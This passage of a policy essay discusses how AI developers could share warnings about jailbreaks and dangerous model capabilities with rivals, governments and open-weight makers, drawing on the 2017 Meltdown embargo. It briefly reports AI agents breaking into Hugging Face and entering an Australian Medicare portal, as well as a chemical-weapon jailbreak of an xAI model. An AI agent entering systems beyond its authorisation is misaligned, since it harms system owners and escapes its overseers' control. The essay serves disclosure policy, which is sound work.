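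Another American channel is still mostly a plan. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn each other of attacks, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task to Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that more than six months later the CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish. IT-ISAC, which is one of these centres, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing ones. In the meantime, companies can report security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems through the voluntary process that CISA (2025) published for its industry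 partners.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws, has no evident role in findings about AI models themselves. The White House (2026) describes it as a way to find and patch vulnerabilities in software and networks. It would cover a hole that an AI model found in a bank's software, but not the model's skill at finding holes or a jailbreak of the model. It is also unclear who would be told about the flaws it handles. Officials declined to name the companies taking part, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). One participant, WaterISAC, identified itself in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). WaterISAC passes warnings to water utilities, which are among the operators that Intel saw no need to tell in 2017. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep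 skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals with controls inside companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. A hazard finding would go from the engineers to the auditor and the board. The signatories did not promise to tell each other or the government, and the accord is not legally binding. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they might use those meetings to pass on warnings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they chose no common auditor or testing method.

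### Who would stand where the BSD projects stood

| Organisation | In the Forum's sharing agreement | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No |
| Smaller developers | No | No |
| Universities | No | No |

xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a chemical-weapon jailbreak. A warning sent through the Forum would not have reached the company either, because xAI is not in the first column.

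**Makers of open-weight models** have the strongest claim to be told. Nolan's sources said the government's review framework seems to leave such models out, and most of their makers, Meta excepted, are outside the Forum. Like the BSD projects, these makers are the only ones who can fix their own product. But an unpatched BSD system endangered mainly the people who ran it, while an open-weight model that gives useful help with a weapon endangers people who don't use it. DragonFly could still fix its system two days after the news broke, but a model maker can't recall copies after release, so it has to be told before then.

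This also weakens the usual reason for leaving such makers out, which is that they can't patch. They can still test their next model for the hazard, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide not to release it, but only if they are told before its release.

**Chinese developers** are the hardest case, since they make many of the strongest open-weight models. In 2017 Lenovo and Alibaba were told early because they were Intel's customers. DeepSeek has no such customer relationship, and the Forum's members have reportedly used their channel to detect copying by firms like it. Telling a Chinese developer could also mean telling its government, if China's two-day reporting rule covers jailbreaks. These are good reasons to send a Chinese developer less detail, but not to send nothing about a jailbreak that works on its model, because anyone who finds the jailbreak can keep using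 that model against people anywhere.

**Universities** are more likely to find a hazard than to fix one. The Graz team found Meltdown and had written the patch that stopped it, yet Intel had not told the team about the flaw. The DNA study's rule, to include anyone able to repeat the work within hours, would bring in some academic groups, but no AI channel has adopted such a rule. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

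Small firms that build products on a large developer's model are in a better position, because the developer can fix the model on its own servers for all its customers at once. A small firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is more like Divio, the small cloud host, because it has to wait for a new version and then install it. Smaller AI developers complain instead that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules. They told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. An embargo among the same few companies would add to those companies' advantage if members could tell customers they had fixed a hazard that outsiders had not yet heard of.

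### Four months against seven

How much late notice matters depends on how soon the outsiders would meet the hazard themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. According to *Policy Pulse*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had come within four months of the closed model it most resembled in cyberattack skills, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro within five. Through 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

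Suppose a developer of closed models finds a dangerous capability in its newest model and tells only its peers for seven months, as long as the chip embargo lasted. If open models lag closed ones by *L* months, and *L* is less than seven, the makers of open models reach the capability 7 − *L* months before anyone tells them about it.

If the lag is four months, others work with the hazard uninformed for three months, and if it is five, for two. With the 2025 gap, they would have done so for one month at most, and in most cases the warning would have come before the hazard. An embargo as long as Meltdown's might have been tolerable for AI capabilities a year earlier, but it no longer is.

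The lag runs from one release to another, but a developer usually finds a hazard in testing before release, which gives it perhaps another month. The open model's maker would also find the capability in testing, however, so the two head starts roughly cancel. A more serious weakness is that both figures are averages over many tasks. An open model may gain one capability early because its maker trained hard for it, and may not gain another for a year.

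The lag doesn't help with jailbreaks. If a prompt already works on the open models that people have downloaded, the makers of those models are exposed from the first day, as the BSD projects were.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, for software flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, it will publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and the rest after 45. Anthropic said different models increasingly find the same bugs, and wrote that "neither assumption" behind its old policy "holds today". It will agree to a longer timetable where the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or where the fix means changing an internet standard.

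Thirty days is much shorter than the four-month lag, so a rule like this would warn the makers of open models in time, but it may not give the people writing the fixes long enough. Anthropic was already holding serious reports that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days. No developer has published a comparable deadline for telling outsiders about a hazard in a model. Judging by the lag, such a deadline could be about three months at most, with the makers of open models told first and the public told later if the details are still dangerous.

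### Competition law, trade secrets and liability

AI companies have the same legal and competitive worries that made meetings between the chip companies rare, and they disagree about how serious those worries are. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for developers to slow down. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* later reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver from competition law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies didn't need one.

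They may have had different kinds of coordination in mind. Competition law mainly forbids rivals to agree on prices or on how much they supply. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is very different, and the Forum's members have shared jailbreaks since 2025 under terms that their lawyers accepted. An agreement among several developers to hold back their models until all of them had fixed a flaw would be much closer to restricting supply. An embargo requires only that developers tell each other about the flaw, unless one company's release would expose the others. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share under competition law and under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Uncertainty about export controls probably most affects the decision whether to warn a Chinese developer.

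The main American law giving some protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and an official told The Record that Gold Eagle relies on it. When the clearinghouse opened on 14 July, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the protections were authorised only until 30 September. The law would also probably not cover a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because it concerns cyber threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Homeland Security's new council for infrastructure companies lacks the liability protections of the council it replaced.

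Trade secrets limit what outside examiners may publish. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reported in *Контроль замість безпеки* that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information. OpenAI had altered the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though the researchers said their main conclusions had survived. The developers' worry is reasonable, because an auditor who works for two rivals could carry one's methods to the other. But what they call a trade secret often overlaps with information about the hazard, and more than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for full independence. The Forum lets members share widely within the group but restricts how they use what they learn. This approach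 suits trade secrets better than a right to edit does, though it works only if the recipients can be trusted or punished.

The last worry is liability, since a written warning to a competitor also proves what its author knew and when. Developers may overrate this danger, judging by the suits against Intel, which buyers lost even though it was public when Intel had learned of the flaws. But those buyers complained mostly about slower computers, and a court might treat people injured with a model's help quite differently.

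The Forum draws a stronger conclusion from the same fear. It recommends that sharing information among companies should not trigger a duty to report to the authorities, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true of minor findings and near misses. For a serious hazard, though, the Forum's rule would let six companies know something that no government did, which is what the senators objected to in 2018. It would be better if telling a rival neither created a duty to report nor excused a company from one.

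### The Medicare notice

Governments can be told late even when a finding concerns their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

This was an incident, not an embargo, and the delay was much shorter than the seven months of 2017. The delay is harder to excuse in one respect, because the chip makers' reasons for leaving governments out did not apply. Only one government was affected, it owned the system, and only it could check what had happened. OpenAI may have needed some days to establish the facts, but a first warning doesn't need a full account, which is the principle behind the European Union's 24-hour rule.

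None of the channels described here would have required OpenAI to act faster. CAISI and Gold Eagle are American, the Forum's agreement binds companies to each other, and the accord came nearly three weeks after the notice.

### The case for a neutral coordinator

A coordinator could keep a list of every developer that might need a warning, including those the large companies would overlook or prefer not to contact. CERT/CC has already done something like this for AI. When it published a notice about two jailbreaks in April 2025, DeepSeek, which belongs to none of the American channels, supplied a statement. Software makers are also used to working with outside coordinators. Anthropic's new policy is to take a report to one if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, down from 30. A researcher who reported a jailbreak to xAI and got no reply could do the same.

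Part of the infrastructure already exists. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC. Opening a VINCE case for a jailbreak and inviting the affected developers would not be a large step.

Meserole opposes new institutions and told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting from scratch. He is right about speed, at least for warnings among the Forum's six members. But trust among the six doesn't help the organisations in the lower half of the table, and the Forum has an interest in remaining the main channel. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning a body of their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they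 hope to launch it, without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a government regulator, and a group founded by three competitors would have trouble persuading a fourth that it was neutral.

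CERT/CC's neutrality is also open to question. The Defense Department sponsors the institute CERT/CC belongs to, and CERT/CC's closer connection with Gold Eagle may make Chinese or European developers slower to share findings with it. A coordinator also can't make anybody act, and DeepSeek's statement reported no fix. CERT/CC's analysts specialize in software, so they could not judge how dangerous a biological finding was.

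The most serious objection to a coordinator is that a store of unfixed jailbreaks and weapon-related prompts would be worth stealing, whoever kept it. The coordinator can avoid this risk by keeping only a list of contacts, a date and a general description of the weakness, which is all it needs to pass on a warning. The finder can hold the prompts and release them to each developer separately, much as IBBIS does with the data withheld from the DNA study. For biological findings, a body like IBBIS would be a better coordinator than CERT/CC.

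Sending a general description of a finding to every developer on the contact list would work for jailbreaks, because the description reveals little. In rare cases the general description is itself dangerous, and sending it would reveal to every developer the part that most needed to be kept secret.
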